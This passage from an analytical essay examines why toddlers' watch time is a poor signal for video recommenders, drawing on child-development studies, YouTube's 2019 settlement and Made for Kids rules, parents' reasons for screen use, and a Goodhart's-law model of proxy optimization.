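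The 24-month-olds did look more at the normal version, but with only 13 children in each group, the gap could be due to chance. An earlier experiment suggests that it was real. In 1981, Daniel Anderson, who later worked on the *Teletubbies* study, and his colleagues showed normal and distorted segments of *Sesame Street* to children aged 24, 42 and 60 months. Children of every age looked less at the distorted ones, though according to Richards and Cronise, the effect held for garbled speech but not for shuffled shots. The children in the 1981 experiment could move around a room that resembled a family room, while those in the *Teletubbies* study sat on a lap at a table, which Pempek and colleagues suspect pushed looking close to its maximum. If so, total looking is more informative about a video when the child has something else to do, as most toddlers do at home.

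In the second ten minutes, toddlers who had started with the distorted version saw the normal one, but they gave it only short looks. Pempek and colleagues suspect that these toddlers had given up on the program for that session, though the children may just have been tired. If they had given up, a toddler's interest in a video depends partly on what played before it, and in a feed that is often something she didn't pick.

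Toddlers also seem to remember a video longer when they can understand it. Sonne, Kingo and Krøjgaard (2018), in *Meaningful Memory?*, showed 18-month-olds a silent 30-second cartoon four times in a row. In one of the cartoons, a snowman jumps up and down until a hat lands on his head. Two weeks later, the children saw the same cartoon next to a new one. Those who had seen the normal version spent 65% of their looking time on the familiar cartoon, a clear sign that they remembered it. Two other groups, one shown a heavily pixelated version that kept the color and movement and the other shown the cartoon cut into one-second pieces and shuffled, showed no sign of remembering.

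### Why a long look isn't a sign of liking

Sonne and colleagues treat the 18-month-olds' longer looking at the familiar cartoon only as evidence of memory, not as a sign that they liked it more. In many similar experiments, children show that they remember a picture by looking longer at the new one beside it. According to one influential account, children tend to look at what is new when the memory is recent and at what is familiar when it is older. Longer looking can therefore result from either novelty or familiarity, and researchers have to use the design of the experiment to determine which.

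Distress can also hold a child's gaze. *Parents' empathic perspective taking and altruistic behavior predicts infants' arousal* reports that children aged 12 or 15 months looked at a sad video 77% of the time, compared with 67% for a happy one and 64% for a neutral one. A recommender that used looking time to measure liking would show these children more sad videos.

People in the room also affect looking. Pempek and colleagues cite a study in which children aged 12 to 18 months watched *Baby Einstein* and *Sesame Street* videos at home. Children looked at the screen 79% of the time when parents did a lot to support their viewing, for example with questions and descriptions, and 47% of the time when parents did little. Children who had seen the video before looked 70% of the time, compared with 59% for those who hadn't. The researchers didn't assign parents to behave in these ways, so part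 of the gap between high and low support may come from children whose interest encouraged their parents to talk. Still, that 32-point gap is larger than the one between *Sesame Street* clips and abstract patterns.

Looks also tend to prolong themselves. Psychologists call this attentional inertia: the longer a child has been looking at a screen, the less likely she is to look away in the next moment. Her heart rate falls, and after about 15 seconds a distraction is less likely to interrupt her. Look lengths roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The chance that a look lasts at least *t* milliseconds is then

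P(look lasts at least t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For 24-month-olds watching the *Sesame Street* movie, Richards and Cronise estimated μ at 9.02 and σ at 1.57. With these values, a look that has lasted one second has about a 47% chance of lasting ten more. For a look that has lasted 15 seconds, the chance is 68%, and for one that has lasted a minute, it is 84%.

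The same result appeared at 6 months and in the session of mostly abstract patterns. In the *Teletubbies* study, heart rate fell more during long looks whether or not the video made sense. Inertia may help a toddler learn to follow a story by keeping her watching across cuts. But it also means that her fifth minute of looking results partly from her fourth, so it isn't independent evidence in the video's favor. Inertia may also keep her watching when one video ends and another starts automatically.

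Looking away can also be useful. A child may turn from the screen because she has learned what she could or because she needs a break. Shepherd argues that trying to prevent this may interfere with learning.

### More looking without more learning

To test this idea, Shepherd ran an experiment in the lab of her adviser, Celeste Kidd. She recruited 55 children aged 3 to 6, some at a science museum and others on campus, and got usable eye-tracking data from 49. Their average age was about five, well past the toddler years.

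Each child learned made-up names for six small toy monsters. A toy appeared on a screen while a friendly voice asked whether the child could see it and repeated its name. Each toy appeared twice. Shepherd randomly assigned the children to see the toys on a plain gray background or in front of silent, colorful videos of natural scenes. The voice was the same in both versions. Parents wore blindfolds or closed their eyes, and listened to music, so they couldn't influence their child.

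The children then took two tests. In the easier one, two toys appeared on the screen, the voice asked the child to find one, and the eye tracker recorded which toy she looked at longer. In the harder one, an experimenter laid all six real toys on a table and asked for them by name, one at a time.

| Measure | Plain background | Moving background |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the screen during the lesson | 81% | 87% |
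| Correct toy, choosing from six on the table | 53% | 47% |
| Correct toy, looking at one of two on the screen | 72% | 72% |
| Fidgeting, from 1 (little) to 5 (a lot) | 2.9 to 3.7 across both groups: 3.7 here | 2.9 |

The children paid more attention to the moving background, a statistically solid difference, but it didn't improve their learning. On the harder test, the gap of six percentage points is about a third of a toy per child, which could easily be chance. Shepherd's discussion describes learning as worse with the moving backgrounds, but the comparison between the groups doesn't support that. With about 25 children in each group, it doesn't rule out a modest difference either.

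Among children who saw the version with a plain background, those who looked at the screen more also learned more names, but among children who saw the moving background, those who looked the most learned the fewest. This reversal was statistically significant after Shepherd controlled for age, but it appeared only on the harder test.

Shepherd's explanation is that the moving scenes overstimulated some children, holding their gaze while overloading their ability to process the lesson. A simpler possibility is that the children who looked most were watching the scenery. But time spent looking at the toy didn't predict learning with either background, which is some evidence against this. Shepherd also didn't assign children to look more or less, so those who found the names hard may have stared more at the moving pictures. Children who saw moving backgrounds also fidgeted less. Most adults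 take sitting still as a sign of learning, but fidgeting was unrelated to how many names a child learned.

This is one small experiment with a single word-learning task and backgrounds unrelated to the lesson. A good children's program might use motion to draw attention to what it is teaching, which could give a different result. The effect of irrelevant motion might be larger for toddlers, who have weaker control over their attention, but the experiment can't show that. It does show that changing a video can get children to look at it more without teaching them more. A platform that compared the two versions by attention alone would have picked the one with the moving background.

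### Baby DVDs and the video deficit

Evidence on younger children comes from research on the DVDs that companies sold to parents as educational in the 2000s. *Do babies learn from baby media?* (DeLoache, Chiong and colleagues, 2010) studied children aged 12 to 18 months at home for four weeks. Some watched a popular vocabulary DVD several times a week. In another group, parents tried to teach the same words during everyday activities, without a video. A control group got neither.

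The children who watched the DVD learned no more of the words than the control group. Those whose parents taught them the words learned the most. Parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate how much their child had learned from it, so parents' enthusiasm was also a poor measure of learning. Georgene Troseth, one of the researchers, said in Vanderbilt University's *Babies learn best from parents, not video* (2010) that babies enjoy such videos but parents shouldn't expect much learning.

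A second trial had a similar result. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers in California randomly assigned 88 children aged 12 to 25 months to watch a *Baby Einstein* video at home five times every two weeks or not to watch it. According to Medical Xpress (2010), there was no evidence after six weeks that the viewers had learned the words the video highlighted. Children who had started watching baby DVDs early had smaller vocabularies, but this doesn't show that the DVDs caused this, because parents worried about a child's language may be more likely to buy them.

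These trials compared video with no video. A larger group of experiments compares video with a person teaching the same thing face to face. Young children usually learn less from the video, a gap that psychologists call the video deficit. *Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 122 results from 59 reports on children up to age six and found an average deficit of about half a standard deviation. This means that if children who learned from video scored at the 50th percentile on a test, those who learned in person would score at the 69th (Education Week, 2020).

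The deficit shrank with age. It was larger when children had to find a hidden object than in other learning tasks, and about the same for live and recorded video. Strouse and Samson warn that the true average may be smaller, partly because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Even at the reported size, the deficit means only that a minute of attention to a screen tends to teach children less than a minute of attention to a person, not that they learn nothing from video. A viewing log can't measure that difference.

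Repetition can close some of the gap. Pempek and colleagues cite an experiment in which children in their second year watched a short video demonstration of an action. With twice as many repetitions, they copied it as well as children who had seen it done in person. This suggests that a toddler who demands the same video again and again may benefit from it. But the children in the DVD trials also watched repeatedly, and they didn't learn the words. According to *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies*, a 2023 review, *Baby Einstein* and similar programs help only when children watch repeatedly and parents comment on what they see. A viewing log can show that a child watched a video repeatedly, but not whether a parent commented on it.

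In *Early Childhood and Digital Media* (2024), Barr, Kirkorian and colleagues conclude that content predicts children's outcomes better than screen time alone. They link well-designed programs to better language and self-control, and poor-quality ones to worse outcomes. Many of these findings are correlations, and families who pick good programs may differ in other ways. But if the programs even partly explain the outcomes, two toddlers with identical watch time could be affected quite differently.

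### Looking at 12, 24 and 36 months

How long a 12-month-old looks at a video shows that it can hold her gaze, and perhaps that she finds it pleasant or soothing. It is very weak evidence that she follows the video, since children this age looked just as long at scrambled *Teletubbies*. They can learn simple actions from a screen, but by 12 months children need about twice as many demonstrations on video as in person, according to *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, a 2022 review. What they learn may not last. In *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants*, 15-month-olds who had watched a person perform some actions could still copy them a day later, but those who had watched a video could not. Other 15-month-olds copied the actions right after the video, so the children had learned them and then forgotten them.

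By 24 months, looking is more informative. Long, unbroken looks suggest that a child is following at least some of the video, though total viewing time is a less precise guide. Children this age also learn from video more reliably. The 24-month-olds in the same memory experiments copied nearly all the actions. On harder tasks, however, toddlers still learn less from video than from a live demonstration. *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?* (Zimmermann, Moser and colleagues, 2015) reports that children aged 2 and 2½ who watched a video of how to put together a three-piece puzzle did significantly worse than those who saw it done live.

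At this age, a parent's help doesn't fully make up for learning from a screen instead of a person. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support*, children who learned from a tablet with a parent's help still did clearly worse than a comparison group who learned from a person, even though the tablet showed each task three times and the person only twice.

The case for judging a video by looking time is strongest at 36 months, when toddlers become preschoolers. *Let's Chat* reviews research in which preschoolers' vocabularies grew after they watched *Sesame Street*. EdCentral summarizes a meta-analysis, of children about 40 months old on average, which found that television and video had a small positive effect on vocabulary in experiments (effect size 0.20), even without an adult's help. In Shepherd's experiment, which included three-year-olds, children who looked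 more at the plain version also learned more.

That last relationship held among children watching the same plain video. A recommender has to compare different videos, which vary in salience as well as in what they teach. If three-year-olds look more at one video than another, it may be easier to follow, or it may just have more going on in the background.

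## Why parents' judgment rarely reaches the ranking system

Most two-year-olds who watch videos have a parent or other adult nearby who may know what the viewing was for, how the child behaved afterward, and whether she was still singing the song at breakfast. Some of this knowledge shapes what toddlers watch, but very little reaches the ranking system.

Parents have the most influence at the start, when they pick the device, the app and often the first video. In interviews for *Parenting a Toddler in the Era of Pervasive Screens* (2023), low-income Mexican American parents said they commonly chose what their child saw, and some allowed only educational videos, cartoons or particular channels. Woods and colleagues found that two-year-olds' scores on tests of self-control did not predict how attention-grabbing their videos were, but children in higher-income families watched somewhat better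 videos. The researchers suggest that parents may still control viewing more than children do at this age.

Even a parent's choice of app can be misleading. In that study, families used the main YouTube site far more than YouTube Kids, but many of the parents didn't know the children's app existed.

A parent's choice lasts only as long as the video she picks. That can be a while if it is a compilation of songs or episodes, as about a third of the videos in the study were. Then autoplay or the child selects the next one. Woods and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that recommendations drive 70% of views on YouTube, though that figure covers viewers of all ages. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who worked on the study, said in the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026) that the algorithm, not the parents, chose much of what families get on YouTube. Both points cast some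 doubt on the idea that parents are mostly in control at age two. A list of videos from a watch history can't resolve the question, because it doesn't show who or what started each one.

A parent can also step in later. Many of the Mexican American parents listened in or stayed nearby, partly so that they could stop a bad video that suddenly came on. Stopping a bad video is a real judgment, but it enters the log as a short watch, just as a stray tap does, or a parent putting the tablet away for dinner. If dinner is ready four minutes into a twelve-minute video about trucks, the log shows that the viewer left a third of the way through. That may count against the video, although nobody minded it. A parent who hears a video from the kitchen and approves of it does nothing, so her approval leaves no record.

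### What the 2019 settlement removed

Toddlers can't give explicit feedback, so it would have to come from their parents, who have fewer ways to give it on children's videos than they used to.

In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent, according to *Google and YouTube Will Pay Record $170 Million for Alleged Violations* (2019) from the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency. The case rested on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which is meant to give parents a say by requiring companies to get their verifiable consent before collecting such data from children under 13. But *COPPAcalypse?*, by the economists Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), explains that free services find this consent difficult to get and rarely worth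 the cost, so the law works more like a ban on collecting the data.

YouTube complied by labeling videos instead of identifying viewers. Since January 2020, creators have had to state whether their videos are "Made for Kids", YouTube's label for child-directed videos. YouTube treats data from anyone who watches such a video as a child's data.

It also switched off several features that parents could have used to express an opinion. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* lists comments, notifications, and saving to a playlist or Watch Later among the disabled features. Losing comments may matter less than losing playlists, since YouTube had already disabled comments on many children's videos in 2019 to keep out predatory ones. A parent who builds a playlist of approved videos has looked at some options and picked the ones she wants, which is about as close to competent choice as a toddler's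 viewing gets. Li and colleagues describe work in which YouTube engineers count saves as a sign of satisfaction, but nobody can save a Made for Kids video to a playlist.

According to Johnson and colleagues, YouTube also rebuilt search and recommendations for these videos to stop using personal data. This may have gone further than the law required, because the rules at the time let companies use some identifiers to personalize content if they didn't use them for other purposes, such as building a profile of someone.

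Johnson and colleagues studied 5,066 popular American channels, comparing child-directed channels with the others before and after the change. Views of the child-directed channels fell by 20% relative to the others. The smaller channels lost the most, while the quarter with the most subscribers had no significant change. This pattern would be expected if the recommender could no longer track individual tastes and relied more on general popularity. But YouTube ended personalized advertising on child-directed videos at the same time, and their creators released 18% fewer videos, so the study can't separate the causes.

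A recommender without personal histories can still base suggestions on the video now playing, and YouTube tells creators that Made for Kids videos are more likely to appear alongside other children's videos. It can presumably also use totals, such as how often people start a video and how long it plays, which include autoplayed minutes and stray taps from every household. The settlement probably removed much of the information about individual families but left most of this noise. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against manipulative design aimed at children, argued on the Brookings panel that the settlement also left the incentive to maximize engagement unchanged.

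### Likes, surveys and cleared histories

The like button isn't among the disabled features, so parents can still use it, but few people do. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, videos on child-directed channels averaged about 5 likes per 1,000 views, compared with 34 on channels with no Made for Kids videos. One likely reason is that the adults who might press the button are often in another room. Children also replay videos, which adds views but not likes.

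At five likes per 1,000 views, a nursery rhyme with 10 million views would have 50,000 likes, which is plenty for comparing it with another nursery rhyme. But it is hard to know which likes come from parents who watched the video and which come from older children or from toddlers tapping the screen. Parents who press the like button may also differ from those who don't.

Surveys can also fail to capture parents' judgment. If one appears while a two-year-old is holding the tablet, her tap is recorded as an answer even though nobody meant to give one. A parent who does answer may have found the video dull but welcomed the quiet and seen that her child was delighted, so she has to decide which of these to rate.

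On a supervised child account, YouTube uses the child's activity for recommendations, and a parent can also pause or clear the search and watch history. It isn't clear how this fits with the limits on Made for Kids videos. Clearing the history is also an imprecise way to express an opinion, because removing one bad video this way erases the good ones too. Parental controls such as blocking a channel are more specific, and a platform could use them as data.

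### One account, several viewers

When an adult does leave an opinion on a video, it often goes into a viewing history she shares with a child. Only 8% of parents with a child under five told Pew Research Center that the child had their own smartphone. Tablets are more common, and 40% of American children have their own by age two, according to Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025). But a child with her own tablet may still watch on someone else's account, and most of the YouTube viewers in the study by Woods and colleagues used a parent's.

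Many toddlers don't watch on a personal device. Woods and colleagues asked 286 of the families in their study where the child mostly watched programs and videos. For 72% it was a television, for 13% a mobile device, and for 15% both. A living-room television can easily record a whole household's viewing under one account.

The Made for Kids label doesn't solve this, because it depends on the video and not on who is watching. YouTube treats a girl as an adult when she watches an unlabeled video about trucks on her father's account, and treats her father as a child when he plays a labeled nursery rhyme to himself. About a quarter of the different videos that the two-year-olds had watched lacked the label, so the usual adult rules apply to those videos.

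Suppose a mother watches two videos a day on her account and her toddler watches five on it, four of them labeled Made for Kids. If YouTube used all seven, the toddler would account for 71% of the history. If it ignored the four labeled videos, the toddler would still account for a third of the rest. The toddler's viewing might be harder to separate out on a six-year-old brother's account, because his cartoons look more like a toddler's videos than the mother's cooking videos do.

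Woods and colleagues raise the possibility that the mixing also works in the other direction, with YouTube's profile of the parent influencing what it offers the child. Parents may also find this hard to check. The families of 42 of the 200 regular viewers in the study provided no list of videos, in some cases because the parent had no access to the device the child usually used.

### Why parents hand over a screen

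If parents' opinions are mostly missing from the log, it matters what they would have said. Coyne, Maximiano Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving media use in early childhood*, followed 467 American children from an average age of about 18 months. Once a year for four years, parents rated how often they let the child use media for each of four reasons, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times a day). The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers for each reason. The curves give these averages for the toddler years:

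| Reason | About 1½ years | About 2½ years |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the child busy while the parent gets things done | 2.40 | 3.02 |
| To educate the child | 2.18 | 2.68 |
| To calm the child when upset | 2.11 | 2.23 |
| Because the child enjoys it | 2.10 | 2.85 |

Keeping the child busy is rated highest at both ages, but only narrowly, and all the ratings are in the lower half of the scale. Enjoyment rises faster and overtakes keeping the child busy after the toddler years. Using media to calm the child peaks at around two and a half and then declines, perhaps because children get better at calming themselves.

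Other surveys suggest that parents often use screens to keep a child occupied. In *An objective assessment of toddlers' physical activity and sedentary levels*, a small study from 2015, 70.5% of parents said their toddler watched screens so that the parents could do household tasks, 65.9% gave entertainment as a reason, and 52.3% gave education. The figure for games was lower in the Mott Poll (2025), where 24% of parents of one- and two-year-olds allowed phone or tablet games to keep the child occupied, compared with 44% of parents of children aged three to five.

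Many parents have more than one reason. In the 2015 study, parents could tick several, and at least 23% must have ticked both occupying the child and education (70.5 + 52.3 − 100). The minimum overlap is higher in Pew's smartphone figures, though they cover children up to 12. Of the parents who let their child use a smartphone, 85% cited entertainment and 69% cited learning, so at least 54% must have cited both.

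Parents' aims also change during the day. In *Young children's screen habits and first-time parents' reflections on screen use* (2024), first-time parents in disadvantaged areas of Sweden described using screens to get things done undisturbed, calm mealtimes, get teeth brushed, help a child fall asleep, and teach the parents' native language. A child's parents may disagree with each other, so a platform trying to follow their intent would sometimes have to choose between them. In *Factors influencing screen time in children aged 0–4 years old* (2026), a mother said her daughter used screens more with the girl's father, who didn't think they were harmful.

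### When keeping the child busy is the goal

These answers support a serious objection to the claim that watch time is a poor measure. Perhaps it doesn't matter that the toddler can't choose competently, because the parent can. She knows what a tablet does, wants the child to stay put while she cooks, and can take the tablet away whenever she likes. A bored child will fuss, and the parent will change the video or put the tablet away. Long, uninterrupted playback therefore means that the parent is getting what she wanted. If she opens the same channel the next evening, that is further evidence.

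On this view, many of the minutes that looked like noise are useful. A parent who needs half an hour doesn't want to return to the tablet every three minutes, so she wants the extra minutes that autoplay adds. It would also be unfair to call this lazy. Radesky said on the Brookings panel that parents reach for YouTube as an "easy button" because they are exhausted, and that some families without childcare use it so that a parent can work from home. A researcher who says these parents should want something more educational is substituting her own aims for theirs.

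For a parent who wants quiet, minutes watched are probably a better measure of a video's success than an expert's rating. They are also fairly good evidence against some videos. If toddlers in thousands of homes reliably stop watching a video after 40 seconds, it is unlikely to keep another toddler busy.

But parents usually want a limited amount of quiet, and watch time has no upper limit. One of the Swedish parents allowed viewing when needed, "for a maximum of 30 min". Suppose a mother needs 20 minutes to make dinner. One series of videos ends at that point and her son wanders into the kitchen. Another keeps him watching for an hour, and he screams when she takes the tablet. If each of the first 20 minutes is worth one point to her and each later minute takes away half a point, the hour is worth nothing overall (20 − 40 × 0.5 = 0), yet the second series has three times the watch time of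 the first. In Hiniker's experiment, preschoolers needed a parent to step in more often when new videos played automatically, which suggests that this burden on parents is real.

Surveys suggest that such overshooting is common. *Screen Time Statistics Reveal How Parents Use Screens as Babysitters* (2025), a survey by the children's hospital Lurie Children's of parents with children aged 13 and under, found that 49% relied on screens every day to help manage parenting. The parents put the ideal amount of screen time at 9 hours a week and the actual amount at 21. The Pew Research Center survey gives weaker support, with 42% of parents saying they could do better at managing their child's screen time and 58% saying they were doing the best they could. Neither result is specific to toddlers. Parents may also give a low ideal because it sounds responsible, so the 12-hour gap is probably overstated.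 Still, if watch time simply measured what parents wanted, there would be no reason to expect a gap.

Watch time can also give a video credit for quiet it didn't cause. In the example of the hour on the sofa, the child spent part of the truck video playing under the table. Her parent got the same quiet whether she watched or played, but the platform counted those minutes as a success for the video.

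The objection is weakest for the choice between videos. A parent who wants quiet would probably accept any of hundreds of videos that hold her child's attention for 20 minutes. She might prefer one that teaches some words or doesn't advertise toys, and at least some parents who want their child occupied also want the child to learn. Since all these videos keep the child occupied about equally well, the recommender needs information about the parent's other preferences to choose between them. Watch time provides little of that information, and the parent doesn't provide any because she is busy cooking.

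A parent's satisfaction with a video also doesn't establish its value to the child. Coyne and colleagues found that parents who initially used media more to occupy or calm a child later reported somewhat more behavior problems, such as hitting. This doesn't show that the videos caused the problems, because parents of a more difficult toddler have more reason to use screens. The study also didn't measure which videos the children watched.

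### How well parents judge

Parents would be imperfect judges even if a platform asked them about every video. In the DVD experiment, parents who liked the DVD overestimated how much their children had learned. Coyne and colleagues also cite research showing that parents often describe media as educational when researchers don't.

Shepherd tested whether adults take a child's stillness as a sign of learning. She showed online participants in the United States two five-second clips of the same child actor watching a video. The child sat still in one clip and fidgeted with both hands in the other. The actor kept looking at the screen in both, so the adults couldn't go by the direction of the child's gaze. Shepherd excluded seven people who couldn't tell which child was moving more. Among the remaining 193 participants, 171 (89%) thought the still child was learning more, and 181 thought the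 still child was more focused.

The adults could not answer "about the same" or "I can't tell", and they saw only five seconds of an actor, which gave them little else to judge by, so the study may exaggerate how confidently people judge real children. Shepherd also didn't specifically recruit parents, who know how their own children behave when interested. Still, the adults' belief is clear, and Shepherd's experiment with toy names doesn't support it, because fidgeting was unrelated to learning. But her team could rate the movements of only 43 children, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

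Asking parents to rate videos would not fully correct watch time, because their ratings would share some of its errors. A parent glancing in from the kitchen at a child watching the toys on moving backgrounds would see the child quiet and absorbed, and might well rate that version higher. The parent would be a much better source on whether she got her 20 minutes and what happened when she took the tablet away.

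## What happens when a system optimizes a signal from viewers who cannot choose

A recommender uses its records of what toddlers watch to pick from an enormous catalog. Picking the highest-scoring video out of many magnifies whatever the score measures, including its errors. In a simple model, some errors do little harm and others get worse with more data. The model's numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for toddlers, and different numbers would give different results.

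### Two viewers and one catalog

Suppose every video has a content value *v* and a salience *s*. Both average zero across the catalog, have a variance of 1 and follow bell curves, so a video with *v* = 1 is one standard deviation better than average. The engagement that the platform logs for a video is

E = a·v + b·s + noise

Here *a* is how strongly the viewer responds to value, and *b* is how strongly she responds to salience. The noise, with a variance of 0.4, covers everything unrelated to the video, such as stray taps or dinner being ready. Value and salience have a correlation of −0.3, so flashier videos tend to be somewhat worse. (Whether this holds for real toddler videos is an empirical question.)

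A competent chooser has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, and a toddler has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8. The covariance between engagement and value is *a* − 0.3*b*, which is 0.77 for the competent chooser and −0.14 for the toddler. Because *E* has a variance of almost 1 for both viewers, these are also the correlations.

Given two equally salient videos, the toddler watches the better one slightly more. Her viewing time still correlates negatively with value because salience mostly determines what she watches, and the more salient videos tend to be worse.

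Suppose the platform recommends the video with the highest *E*. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million averages 4.86. Multiplying either number by the correlation gives the expected value of the recommended video, in standard deviations.

| Source of the signal | Correlation with value | Top video of 100 | Top video of a million |
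|---|---|---|---|
| Competent chooser | +0.77 | +1.93 | +3.74 |
| Toddler | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.68 |
| Competent chooser, noise averaged away | +0.99 | +2.49 | +4.83 |
| Toddler, noise averaged away | −0.18 | −0.45 | −0.88 |
| Toddler, value and salience unrelated | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.47 |

A larger catalog helps a viewer who can choose well but hurts a toddler. A video at −0.68 is worse than about three-quarters of the catalog, so picking at random would be better for the toddler. Because the correlation is weak, individual picks vary widely, and the top video of a million would still be better than average about a quarter of the time.

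The recommender works as designed in both cases and is equally good at finding what each viewer responds to. The toddler's top video out of a million has an expected salience of +3.74, the same as the expected value of the competent chooser's top video.

### Why more data doesn't help

Averaging over thousands of homes removes the noise of stray taps from *E*. This makes the already good signal from competent choosers nearly perfect, but it makes recommendations for toddlers worse, because the noise had been pushing those recommendations toward a random pick.

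The effect of salience doesn't average out across homes, because the same bright video attracts toddlers in all of them. This kind of consistent error is a bias, but not every bias affects a ranking. If autoplay added ten minutes to every video's watch time, the order would stay the same. Autoplay distorts the ranking when it adds more time to some videos than to others, such as long videos or those the recommender already tends to play next.

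When value and salience are unrelated, the toddler's signal is weak, but more selection still helps slightly. In general, more selection lowers the value of the chosen videos when the correlation between value and salience is below −*a*/*b*. For the toddler, that threshold is −0.125, so even a slight tendency for flashy videos to be worse is enough. For the competent chooser, it is −8, which is impossible because correlations can't go below −1.

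The result also depends on the child's age. With the correlation at −0.3 and *b* at 0.8, a toddler's signal would correlate positively with value once *a* passed 0.24. Two-year-olds look longer at a program they can follow than at a scrambled one, while one-year-olds don't, which suggests that *a* grows over the toddler years. In the model, a child who is far from competent can still give a useful signal. For a three-year-old with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, the correlation between signal and value would be +0.30, and the top video of a million would have an expected value of +1.46.

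A mixed audience also helps. If toddlers and competent choosers watch the same videos, and those videos are equally good for both groups, the combined signal becomes positive once the competent choosers account for about 15% of the weight. But few competent choosers watch videos of plastic eggs for themselves.

A platform can correct a misleading signal by reversing it, but only if it knows the sign of the signal's correlation with value, which watch time alone can't reveal. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) assumes that platforms can do this in its model of how they should combine clicks, likes and other behaviors. It calls a behavior "value-faithful" if users do it more with the better of two videos. If users do it more with the worse one, the model uses the opposite behavior as the signal, such as not clicking instead of clicking. For the toddler, this would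 mean recommending whatever she watches least, and the least-watched of a million videos would have an expected value of +0.68. But if value and salience were unrelated, the same method would give −0.47.

Milli and colleagues also prove that, when producers don't manipulate the signals, the best weight for each behavior is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose toddlers' watch time has a faithfulness of 0.1 and, because there is so much of it, a variance of only 0.01, while a survey of parents has a faithfulness and variance of 1. Watch time then gets ten times the survey's weight (0.1/0.01 = 10, compared with 1/1 = 1). This is sensible if watch time's faithfulness really is 0.1, but if it is −0.1, the platform gives its largest weight to a signal that tends to be higher for less valuable videos.

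### Whether this is Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail. In the simplest, called regressional, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest-scoring items score high partly because they are good and partly because of the noise. The competent chooser's top video of a million has an engagement score of 4.86 but an expected value of only 3.74. Any imperfect measure leads to some shortfall of this kind, but the video is still excellent.

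*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind of failure seems the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. In practice, that means shrinking each score toward the average, with less reliable scores shrunk more. For toddlers, the correction again requires knowing the correlation. A statistician who knew it was −0.14 would reverse the ranking instead of shrinking the scores.

Salience matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, something other than the goal that also raises the proxy. In their simplest version, it acts as extra noise. The toddler's case is worse because salience is negatively related to value, so selecting for salience selects against value.

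Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. For the mother who needs only 20 minutes to make dinner, watch time stops measuring what she wants after those 20 minutes. Likewise, a little motion could help a child notice what matters, while a lot could overwhelm her. The model doesn't cover this kind of failure because its relationships are assumed to be straight lines.

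In causal failure, the optimizer changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Autoplay is a nearly pure example because it adds watch time without making the videos better.

In adversarial failure, other people respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's main example is the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. If watch time earns money, video makers have a reason to add fast cuts and bright colors, even if they mean no harm, and this would change the catalog itself. If they put effort into salience instead of value, the correlation between salience and value could fall further below zero.

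The basic toddler problem may not belong under Goodhart's law. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional failure doesn't seem like what the original law was about. Goodhart wrote about a statistical regularity that collapses once someone uses it for control. Clicks on YouTube fit this description fairly well, since they were more informative before creators started writing misleading titles. In the toddler model, no such regularity collapses, because the correlation is already −0.14 before anyone optimizes anything. Optimization only makes that correlation matter more. Optimizing less would limit the damage, but the measure would still be poor.

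### How bad it can get

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, or how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. The analysis assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is false for toddlers' viewing if flashier videos are also worse.

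Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They find that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign. Stricter selection keeps improving the goal, even though the measure's correlation with the goal weakens among the top items. The competent chooser is in this position, because the error, defined as *E* − *v*, has a variance of 0.46, while value has a variance of 1. Engagement has a correlation of 0.77 with value across the whole catalog but only about 0.35 among the top 1% of videos.

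For the toddler, the error has a variance of 2.28, so the condition fails. The expected value of the top video keeps falling as the catalog grows, which meets Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition of the strong form. Bell curves don't protect the toddler, although they are often the safe case in this literature.

Errors with heavier tails can be worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, so a very high score nearly always indicates a large error. They also assume that large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, so under strict selection the goal falls toward its minimum. Watch time could plausibly have such a tail, because a television can play for hours in an empty room. Averaging over many homes would reduce the problem for a popular video, but a new video with 50 views could rank highly because a few televisions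 were left on.

### Users of two minds

Adults respond to salience too, and many regret evenings spent on videos they kept choosing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this by dividing a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, though the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

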